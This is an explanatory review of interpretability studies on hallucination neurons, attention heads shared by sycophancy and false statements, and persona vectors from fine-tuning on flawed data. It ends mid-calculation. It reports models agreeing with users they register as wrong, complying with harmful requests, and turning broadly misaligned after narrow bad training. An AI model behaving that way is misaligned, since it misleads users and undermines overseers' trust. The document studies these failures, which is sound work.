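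On the fifth check, the neuron sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Probably many neurons carry the signal, and each run of the procedure picks a few of them.

This complicates the search for mechanisms that several failures share. A researcher could run the same procedure on hallucination and on sycophancy and get two sets of neurons that don't overlap, even if both failures depended on the same larger group of neurons.

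### Silencing the neurons

Silencing these neurons in Gemma made its answers slightly less accurate, although it should have made them more accurate if the neurons help to produce hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues silenced the nine neurons from their main TriviaQA run and tested the model on 500 questions with five random seeds. Accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, a drop of 1.4 points. The one-point difference amounts to about five questions in 500. Doubling the activity of the selected neurons also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490.

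Cavus and colleagues compare silencing the selected neurons with leaving the model alone, not with silencing random ones, so their test does not establish their conclusion that the effect is statistically significant beyond the random baseline. The MedGemma result is even harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Silencing the selected neurons lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 0.9 points, from 0.486 to 0.477, while silencing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points, to 0.504.

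At most, the experiment suggests that the selected neurons contribute a little to answering trivia questions in Gemma. It does not show that they cause hallucination, since silencing them lowered accuracy instead of raising it. It is not clear evidence against that idea either. The scoring marks a refusal as incorrect, so accuracy would also fall if silencing the neurons made the model admit ignorance more often, as the over-compliance hypothesis predicts. Cavus and colleagues also counted every neuron with a nonzero weight, while Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Some of the nine may therefore be more active on right answers, and silencing those could easily lower accuracy. The study also did not test general ability, so the drop may instead reflect slight damage to the model.

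In the models that Vaddi and Vaddi tested, silencing neurons of this kind changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points. Other studies have also found good detection with little control. *Week 2* reports that a set of sparse autoencoder features detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.848 but had almost no effect on compliance when Nguyen scaled them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated fake cases from real ones perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the direction used to change the model's behaviour was only 0.12 to 0.20 in four models.

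The best evidence that silencing selected neurons can reduce errors comes from a study of invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to list academic papers from memory. They checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) separately. To make the selection less arbitrary, they combined the sparse and dense penalties, repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. For each of these fields, this left 30 to 224 of the model's roughly 1.77 million neurons, compared with none when they shuffled the labels.

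Silencing the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and silencing the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Silencing random neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields. These results are encouraging but uncertain, because each condition covered only about 100 references, silencing the year and venue neurons lowered accuracy in those fields, and the overall comparison with random neurons narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062).

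### Do the neurons work in other subjects?

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether one set of neurons can detect hallucinations in every domain. In each of five models, they trained a classifier on each of six domains and tested each classifier on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 when classifiers were tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested on other domains, which is not far above chance. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains and has no universal neural signature.

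The six domains are general trivia, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial phrases, school science, moral judgement and code vulnerabilities. Vaddi and Vaddi count every wrong answer as a hallucination, which makes sense for trivia and probably for science. But a model that labels an upbeat sentence about profits as neutral has misread the sentence rather than invented a fact. Moral judgement and code vulnerabilities are also classification tasks, and mistakes there may have little to do with hallucination in the usual sense. The study mostly measures whether the neurons that predict errors on one task also predict errors on a very different one.

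The code task was so hard to predict, with an AUROC of 0.585 even within the domain, that there was little to transfer. But the gap remains when the code task is excluded, with average AUROCs of 0.823 within a domain and 0.590 across domains.

Answer format may explain some of these results. The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. These are the only two multiple-choice tasks in the study, though Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the transfer occurs because both require structured reasoning. Format could also matter for the strangest results. In one 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on a moral judgement test set of only 66 cases, which means it tended to rate right answers as more likely to be errors than wrong ones. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so neurons that merely respond to the chosen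 answer would produce this pattern if the model answered "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on the other. Vaddi and Vaddi instead interpret such scores as evidence that the same neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

Classifiers transfer better between sets of factual questions. Those that Cavus and colleagues trained on one of their three sets scored between 0.626 and 0.868 on the other two. This makes it more likely that the very low scores across the six domains reflect differences in task as well as subject.

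The references provide a cleaner test, because an invented author and an invented title are both plainly hallucinations and can occur in the same line. Chen and colleagues trained probes that detected errors in their own field with an AUROC of 0.812 to 0.922 but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 in other fields, so transfer failed almost completely. Each probe was trained only on tokens from its own field, so the training data for the year probe contained no names. Even so, this result is stronger evidence than the six-domain result that a detector for one kind of hallucination need not work on another.

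Probes can transfer poorly between domains even when the domains share a common signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied probes for true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's examples but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the data together worked well on everything, including sycophancy, so a shared direction existed that the probes trained on narrower data had missed. Vaddi and Vaddi do not report a classifier trained on all six domains at once, so their results don't rule out a shared signal either.

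A shared direction like this may still be useless for repair. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along domain-specific directions, it became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse.

### Wrong associations and missing knowledge

Hallucinations also differ within a single subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors that rest on a real association from those that don't. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using a real link between Obama and the city where he lived and worked for years. They call this an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and names Portland as her birthplace, its guess is an unassociated hallucination.

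They sorted the errors by blocking attention from the words naming the subject and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since correct answers vary around that average, but the two groups behaved very differently in later tests.

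Associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers inside the model. Information about the subject travelled through the layers in a similar way, and the activations at the last token largely overlapped. A probe on those activations separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated ones was only 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A classifier such as the one for H-Neurons might therefore mostly detect missing knowledge, and miss many confident errors about familiar subjects. For the most popular subjects in their data, associated hallucinations made up 14% of all answers.

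Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to refuse questions that led to one type of hallucination while still answering those it got right. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated hallucinations, about as often as it refused questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated hallucinations worked poorly for both types, with the model refusing 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

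Over-compliance might therefore explain some hallucinations and have nothing to do with others. A model that names a city when asked where a stranger was born could be answering because the user seems to want an answer. The Obama error doesn't need that explanation, because the model retrieves the wrong fact by much the same process as it retrieves right ones.

### Rerunning the tests on other failures

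The most ambitious claim about H-Neurons is that they also influence sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Neither Cavus and colleagues nor Vaddi and Vaddi tested this, but Nguyen reran three of the four behavioural tests on Gemma-3-4B, using different harmful prompts and adding some random controls.

*Week 2* reports two effects that held up. Raising the neurons' activity from zero to three times its normal level increased acceptance of false premises by 4.8 percentage points. It also raised agreement with misleading passages from 64.2% to 70.5%, while scaling eight random sets of neurons left agreement at about 66%. The second effect came from a minority of questions, since 862 of the 1,000 answers stayed the same at every setting.

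The misleading-passage test replaced the original instruction with one that told the model to answer from its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with established facts. This made following the passage clearly a failure, but also a failure to do what the user had asked. A general tendency to satisfy requests should have made the model follow that instruction more closely, so the result fits better with a tendency to trust whatever text is in the prompt.

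For harmful requests, the result depended on the limit on reply length. With the original study's limit of 256 tokens, harmful compliance rose by 6.2 points. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it rose by 3.0 points, from 30.4% to 33.4% (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 7.2). Nguyen traced the difference to the long moral disclaimers that the model often wrote before giving dangerous help when the neurons were silent. The shorter limit cut off these replies before the harmful part. At higher activity the disclaimers were shorter, so more of the harmful part reached the judge. The original slope for jailbreaks may have the same flaw, at least in models that write such disclaimers.

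The neurons may still affect how harmful the replies are. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a later summary of the project, reports results from two versions of a grading scheme applied to the same replies. Per unit of scaling, the share of harmful replies rose by 2.30 points under the first version and by 0.46 points under the second, and only the first result was clearly above zero. However, under the second version, the share of replies with substantive harmful help rose by 2.00 points (interval 0.11 to 3.87). Only one random set of neurons served as a control.

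None of these replications reran the sycophancy test, so that link still rests on the original experiment, which had no random control.

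## Tracing the attention heads that sycophancy and lying have in common

The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger for attention heads than for the hallucination neurons. In April 2026, Pandey compared the heads that respond when a user states a wrong answer with those that respond when a model judges whether a statement is true, and found that they are mostly the same. Researchers had already traced sycophancy to particular heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), for example, describes the 64 heads with the largest effect on a model's answer when a user challenges it. Pandey added the comparison with other tasks. If the same heads respond to any false statement, a sycophantic model may be registering the user's error and agreeing anyway.

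### Comparing wrong answers with right ones

Pandey used four tasks:

- Sycophancy: the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in some prompts and right in others.
- True or false: the model reads a statement that gives an answer and has to judge it.
- Instructed lying: the prompt tells the model either to assert a wrong answer or to answer honestly.
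- Opinion: the prompts agree or disagree with contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza."

The trivia questions differ between tasks, so a head can't rank highly on two of them merely because it responds to the same names.

In the true-or-false task, which Pandey calls "factual lying", the model only reads statements, some of them false, and does not lie. The main result is therefore an overlap between two situations in which the prompt contains a false claim. The sycophancy prompts are also sorted by whether the user is wrong, regardless of whether the model corrects the user or gives in. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that heads found by this contrast probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion.

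### Counting the shared heads

For each head, Pandey measures how much its contribution to the residual stream differs between wrong and right answers:

importance = ‖W_O(v̄_wrong − v̄_right)‖

Here v̄ is the head's average output over one set of prompts, and W_O is the matrix that maps this output into the stream. The score is a length, so it does not record the direction the head writes in.

The next step is to take the top K heads for each task, where K is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 208 heads, and √208 is about 14.4, so K is 15. If the two rankings were unrelated, each of the top 15 heads for sycophancy would have a 15 in 208 chance of also being in the top 15 for the true-or-false task. The expected number of shared heads would be:

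15 × 15/208 ≈ 1.08

The actual number is 13. Unrelated rankings would produce such a large overlap less than once in a quadrillion tries.

The heads in some layers may write more on every task, which could by itself make the overlap larger than unrelated rankings would produce. Pandey therefore shuffled the heads only within their own layers, and the real overlap was still larger than the shuffled overlap in all eight models tested (p < 0.0001). Gemma-2-2B still shared 13 of 15 heads when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another factual task that required judging correctness, but only 5 when the replacement did not require it.

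Since the expected overlap is about one head in every model, the ratio of observed to expected overlap can be much higher in a large model. A complete overlap would be 14 times chance in Gemma-2-2B but 71 times chance in a model with 5,120 heads. The shared fraction is easier to compare across models. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, it ranges from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The table gives counts for some of these models and for Llama-3.3-70B, a later version of one of them. A dash means the paper gives no count.

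| Model | Heads | K | Shared by sycophancy and true or false | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying | Shared by sycophancy, true or false, and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 | 11 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 10 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | – | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 | 26 | 29 |

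Some of this overlap is probably unrelated to truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, 41 of the top 100 sparse autoencoder features for sycophancy were also in the top 100 for the true-or-false task, but 24 were in the top 100 for judging whether a film review was positive.

### Patching heads and connections

A head can have a large output without affecting the answer, so Pandey also ranked heads by activation patching, copying each head's activation from a right-answer run into a wrong-answer run. By this ranking, the sycophancy and lying tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

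An overlap of three is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance. But ranking heads by how much they write gave Llama-3.1-8B an overlap of 21 out of 32, so the two methods give very different results for that model. The 40 to 87% range describes heads that write differently when a claim is false, and the share of heads that affect the answer in both tasks may be much lower in some models.

Path patching tests individual connections by changing a head's output only where one later head, or the final unembedding, receives it. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on the true-or-false task. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the correlations between tasks were 0.988 to 0.995. These results are the strongest evidence for a shared circuit, although a few strong connections can produce a very high correlation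 even if the many weak ones differ. In Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey measured only the heads' direct effects on the output because tracing connections between heads required too much computation.

### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69% to 70%. So in this model, the heads reduce sycophancy. If they carry the information that the user is wrong, silencing them removes what the model would use to correct the user.

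The unchanged accuracy is encouraging for anyone who wants to change sycophancy alone, but it complicates the claim of a shared mechanism. The heads respond to false statements in both tasks, yet Gemma-2-2B depends on them only to disagree with users who are wrong. It can classify an isolated statement without them, presumably by another route. The rise in sycophancy could also come from a general tendency to say yes when the heads are silenced. The true-or-false test might not reveal that tendency because it asks for different words, so it would help to know how often the altered model agreed with users who were right.

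Other models did not all respond the same way. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong user in the test before any change, and silencing its shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Its true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50%, but this is the level expected from guessing on a balanced test, so it could not have fallen meaningfully. The same kind of edit made one model more sycophantic and another less, so finding the shared heads is not enough to know how to repair a model.

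Qwen3-8B is good evidence that models register errors they don't mention. In Gemma, the shared direction promotes words such as "none" and "nothing" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other, so the heads might just be preparing the answer "no". That can't be the whole explanation in Qwen3-8B, because 25 of its top 34 heads distinguished wrong claims from right ones in both tasks, even though the model agreed with the user when the user was wrong.

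The paper's title, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, goes further than this. Gemma-2-2B misjudged about three in ten statements in the true-or-false task, so it often has no correct answer to override. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) first asked each question without pressure to see whether the model answered it correctly. On one set of questions in six languages, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned a correct answer under pressure in 23% of trials and changed an answer that was already wrong in 41%. For GPT 5.4 mini, a stronger model, the figures were 16.5% and 14.7%. A signal that the user is wrong could help the model keep its correct answers, but it could help much less with questions the model could not answer.

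### Why silencing fails at 70 billion parameters

In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages, and sycophancy rose by only 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Pasting activations from right-answer runs into the same heads closed about 13% of the gap between wrong-answer and right-answer runs, compared with less than 1% for random heads. Both interventions had an effect in Mistral-7B.

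The proposed explanation is redundancy. Suppose ten groups of heads each write one unit of a "the user is wrong" signal, and the model disagrees whenever the total is above five. Silencing one group leaves nine units, so the model still disagrees. Removing the signal's direction from the residual stream deletes all ten units, so the model agrees. The real models behaved somewhat like this. Silencing the shared heads had little effect, but removing the sycophancy direction from the stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B.

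Redundancy is plausible, since the 57 heads are only 1.1% of the model's total, but these experiments don't establish it. A direct test would silence larger and larger groups of heads until sycophancy changed. The two 70B models scored −5.2% and −20.1% on Pandey's measure of necessity, compared with +0.1% and −3.4% for random heads. If the heads were redundant, their scores should be near zero rather than clearly negative. Pandey adds that Llama-3.3-70B's starting rate of 3.5% leaves little room for change, but silencing the heads was predicted to raise sycophancy, and a low starting rate leaves plenty of room for an increase.

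The idea that a model first detects an error and then overrides it also has less support at this size. Pandey applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between trials where the model resisted and trials where it gave in peaked before the final layer and then shrank. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference peaked at the final layer, so no late override was visible.

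In Qwen2.5-72B, silencing certain late feed-forward layers strongly changed the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing, while barely changing what the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction. The heads are therefore only part of what produces the final answer.

### Opinions use the same heads but another direction

In Qwen3-8B, sycophancy, the true-or-false task and opinions share 23 of their top 34 attention heads, even though the direction for opinions is almost at right angles to the direction for factual correctness.

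The importance score allows this combination because it measures only the length of what a head writes. Suppose a head's output differs by (3, 0) between wrong and right facts and by (0, 2) between the two kinds of opinion prompt. Its scores are 3 and 2, which could put it near the top of both rankings. But the dot product of the two differences is zero, so steering along one would not move the model along the other.

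Silencing the heads common to all three tasks had small effects on agreement with opinions, which fell by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B and rose slightly in Gemma-2-2B. Silencing these heads is therefore not a single fix for both factual sycophancy and agreement with opinions.

The right angle may not appear in every model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared replies that gave in to a user's pushback with replies that did not. They made one direction from factual conversations and another from conversations about opinions. The two directions were nearly the same in Gemma-3-12B, with a cosine of 0.84, but had a cosine of −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, steering with two separate vectors reduced sycophancy more than steering with one combined vector. The lowest rates the researchers could reach without spoiling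 the replies were 9% for factual sycophancy and 7% for opinion sycophancy with separate vectors, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined vector.

Pandey had also tested Llama-3.1-8B for overlap between sycophancy and the true-or-false task, but did not include a Gemma-3 model in the main panel. The contrasts also differ, since Baez and colleagues look at whether the model gave in, while Pandey's factual direction depends on whether a claim is false. Two kinds of giving in could share a direction even if that direction is unrelated to truth.

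### What remains after training against sycophancy

Pandey found that sycophancy dropped from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B. The drop came from later training, since both versions start from the same pre-trained model, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. When further preference training turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B, sycophancy increased 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks rose only from 0.846 to 0.848.

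Companies change many things between versions, so Pandey also ran a controlled experiment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply corrected the user when the user was wrong and agreed when the user was right, so the model could not succeed by always disagreeing. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey also ran a placebo version with the same prompts but chose the preferred reply at random.

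To check whether the shared signal survived further training of the models, Pandey trained a probe on sycophancy prompts and tested it on true and false statements. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, within a margin of 0.05 set in advance. This shows that a common pattern survived in the activations, but it is less direct evidence about the circuit because the paper does not report a new count of the shared heads.

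A model has to register an error in order to correct it, so a good repair should leave that signal in place. Pandey's description of the training as masking the circuit therefore makes its survival sound too much like a failure. In Llama, removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by more in the newer version than in the older one, as it would if the newer model relied more on the signal to disagree. A different prompt could still make the model ignore the signal again. The training and test prompts in the controlled experiment used the same wording with different trivia questions, so the large reductions may not extend to longer conversations or other forms of flattery.

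### Several sycophancies on shared heads

Several studies conclude that sycophancy is more than one behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates agreement with a false claim (sycophantic agreement), agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise such as "You are brilliant." In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but their cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0 point.

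Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding fits the shared-heads result better than their title suggests. In both kinds of agreement the model repeats the user's claim, and the only difference is whether the claim is true. The two directions can separate only if later layers carry some information about its truth, and Pandey also found that they do. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied only the residual stream, so the same heads could be writing along both directions. Praise is a stronger case for a separate behaviour, but the researchers added the flattering phrases to the responses, so part of the praise direction may simply represent those words.

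Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied both levels in one model, Gemma-2-9B. They used persona prompts to produce sycophancy motivated by warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. The three modes were easy to tell apart in the residual stream but mostly used the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the others, and none was specific to either of the other two. The paper's abstract mentions distinct attention circuitry, but its detailed results mostly show shared heads with different directions.

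The disagreement with *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) is harder to resolve this way, because that study also compared heads. Genadi and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model abandons a correct answer after the user expresses doubt, and compared these with probes for truthfulness. In Gemma-3-4B, the probe directions had an average cosine of −0.22, and the two sets of top 32 heads had 32% in common, or about ten heads. Two random sets of 32 from the model's 272 heads would share about four, so the overlap is above chance but well below Pandey's figures. Steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but didn't stop the model from giving in, while steering against sycophancy made it give in less often.

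Pandey attributes the lower overlap to differences in prompt format. But Pandey's tasks also differ in format, and their heads still overlap heavily. A more likely explanation is that the two studies compared different things. Pandey's heads distinguish users who are wrong from users who are right, whereas Genadi and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish a model that gives in from one that doesn't. A model could use one set of heads to register the error and a partly different set to respond to the pressure. The attention patterns support this. The heads that Genadi and colleagues found attend strongly to the user's disagreement. The top heads in Pandey's Gemma-2-2B attend to mostly the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, which suggests that they pass on a judgement made earlier in the network.

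If so, the shared heads feed into the decision to agree, and that decision may be part of a more general process. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that deference to users and updating on other sources in the prompt rise and fall together and draw on overlapping weights. It suggests that factual sycophancy occurs when a model treats the user's view as stronger evidence than it is. Nguyen's finding that the hallucination neurons affect trust in misleading passages would fit that account.

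It also implies a side effect, because users are sometimes right. When a user challenged Gemma-3-4B in experiments by Genadi and colleagues, its answer changed from right to wrong on 21% of questions and from wrong to right on 11%. An intervention that makes a model ignore every challenge would prevent both kinds of change.

### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues' results also appear to contradict Pandey's. Their truth probes mostly failed on sycophantic lying, while Pandey's probes transferred well from sycophancy to the true-or-false task in three models. Pandey suggests that probes on the full residual stream learn too many details of one task, and that simpler directions capture what the tasks share. But according to an appendix to Pandey's paper, the probes that transferred well were logistic regressions on the residual stream, as were Ying and colleagues' probes. The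 labels are a better explanation here too. In Ying and colleagues' sycophantic examples, the model had changed its answer, so their probe had to detect a false answer from the model rather than a false claim from the user.

Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their data detected both sycophancy and truth, so they do not conclude that the two are unrelated. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated this several times. The first direction was at least 85% accurate on every kind. After removing these general directions, they still found directions that worked on one kind but were close to chance on the rest. Other directions worked on several kinds but not all. They call this a spectrum from general to specific truth directions.

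Later training moves sycophancy along this spectrum. Truth probes detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. This drop is compatible with the same heads persisting through training, because a head can stay important while the direction it writes changes.

The same study gives a reason to distrust many of the cosines in this debate. An ordinary cosine treats every dimension equally, even though activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look like near opposites. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, weighting by variance gives:

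(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × −3) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 9) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

On real data, the two probes would mostly agree. Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The −0.22 from Genadi and colleagues is an ordinary cosine between probe weights, so it may make sycophancy and truthfulness look more separate than they are.

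### How much perfect separation proves

Several of these studies report probes that separate kinds of behaviour almost perfectly. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that can happen even when the labels mean nothing. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a textbook, explains the reason with Cover's theorem. If p points in general position in m dimensions receive random labels, the chance that a flat boundary through the origin separates them perfectly is:

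P(p, m) = (1/2)^(p−1) × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, m−1)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane, this gives (1/8) × (1 + 3) = 1/2. The chance is one half whenever there are twice as many points as dimensions. In high dimensions, the chance is close to one with fewer points than that and close to zero with more.

Jain and colleagues used 948 situations under four conditions, which gave 3,792 activations per layer. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions. With far fewer than twice as many activations as dimensions, a boundary could almost certainly separate the activations even if they were labelled at random. Perfect separation of training data is also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports it in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, on subjects as different as cities and sarcasm.

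However, the theorem can't explain why the probes in Jain and colleagues' study were also 100% accurate on test data from layer 14 onward, because fitting random labels doesn't help a probe classify new examples. The three modes do differ inside the model, but part of the difference must come from the persona prompts, which contain different text. When the researchers removed the personas and relied on the situations alone, accuracy was still 96.7% at layer 18, but the situations differed in that test. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be picking up regularities in the text.

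*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission, describes a more extreme case involving three versions of a Qwen-3 model, one trained to be sycophantic, one trained to be long-winded and one trained normally. Their measured sycophancy was nearly identical (0.409, 0.408 and 0.407), yet probes at one layer could tell the versions apart with 99.9 to 100% accuracy. The submission presents this as evidence of hidden misbehaviour, but separate training runs change a model's activations in many ways, so a probe can identify the version without detecting any difference in sycophancy.

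Interventions give a better idea of what the separated patterns do. In Gemma-3-4B, a residual-stream probe from Genadi and colleagues detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy. Steering the residual stream with such probes left the sycophancy rate almost unchanged, at 41.2% compared with 40.7%, but steering selected attention heads lowered it to 34.4%. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering heads lowered the rate from 51.7% to 25.0%, while random directions in the heads lowered it only to 42.7%.

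Jain and colleagues similarly found that directions that can produce a mode of behaviour may not be needed to sustain it. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing the directions from a run that already showed one of these modes had less than 7% of the effect of silencing the whole layer.

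## Measuring how training on one bad trait changes others

Researchers can also look for shared mechanisms by training a model on one fault and checking whether others appear. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on wrong answers to maths problems flattered users, invented facts and expressed malicious views. The researchers tracked such changes with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and used the same vectors to try to prevent the changes.

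### Extracting a direction for a trait

The procedure starts with a trait's name and a short description. According to the news article *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then writes pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions for a conversation), such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions, such as how people should treat animals. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe five pairs of prompts, and use 20 questions to extract the vector and another 20 to test it.

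The model under study answers each question under both prompts. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers keep only those that follow their prompt. They average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the formula for N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ h₊(qᵢ) − (1/N) Σ h₋(qᵢ)

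Here h₊(qᵢ) is the average activation for question i under the prompt that asks for the trait, and h₋(qᵢ) is the average under the opposite prompt. Anything the two sets of answers share, such as language or topic, cancels out. But if the evil answers are also ruder or less truthful, the evil vector may still partly represent rudeness or untruthfulness.

Anthropic focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding each trait's vector while the model ran produced the expected behaviour. But these traits differ slightly from the failures measured in earlier experiments. Anthropic describes sycophancy as insincere flattery, whereas Pandey studied agreement with wrong answers. The hallucination vector comes from prompts that encourage the model to make things up, so it may be largely unrelated to errors a model makes because it lacks the answer.

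### What flawed data did

The researchers built eight fine-tuning datasets, including some whose only obvious flaws were mistakes in maths or medical advice. Training on the flawed maths increased evil, sycophancy and hallucination together, and training on the flawed medical advice also made a model more evil. Across the fine-tuned models, how far a model moved along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of that trait a judge found in its answers.

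The vectors also helped predict a dataset's effects before training. The researchers compared the activations for the dataset's answers with those for the model's own answers to the same questions, and measured the difference along each vector. In a large collection of real conversations, the examples with the largest difference along the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophancy when the researchers trained on them. Some of the examples that taught bad traits would look harmless to a human reader. Requests for romantic roleplay, for instance, scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

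Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested how the size of the mistakes in training data affects a model's other behaviour. They had models write wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, and then make each answer worse three times. They sorted the answers into five levels and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level and on correct answers. When the training answers were about maths, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. The fine-tuned models also moved along several of the eight trait vectors that the researchers measured, especially those for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

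However, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found almost no evil after training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on incorrect advice. If the advice was only mildly wrong, this would fit the results of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. Su, Zhou and colleagues also defined misalignment strictly, requiring clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts.

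### Why several traits might rise together

At least three things could explain why training on one bad trait also increases others. Training may change one underlying disposition that affects all the traits. The traits may be separate but have overlapping directions, so that moving along one also means moving along another. Or the training examples may contain several faults, and the model may learn each of them.

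Suppose that the evil direction is (1, 0) and the sycophancy direction is (0.6, 0.8), and that training moves the average activation by (5, 0). The movement along the evil direction is 5. Along the sycophancy direction it is:

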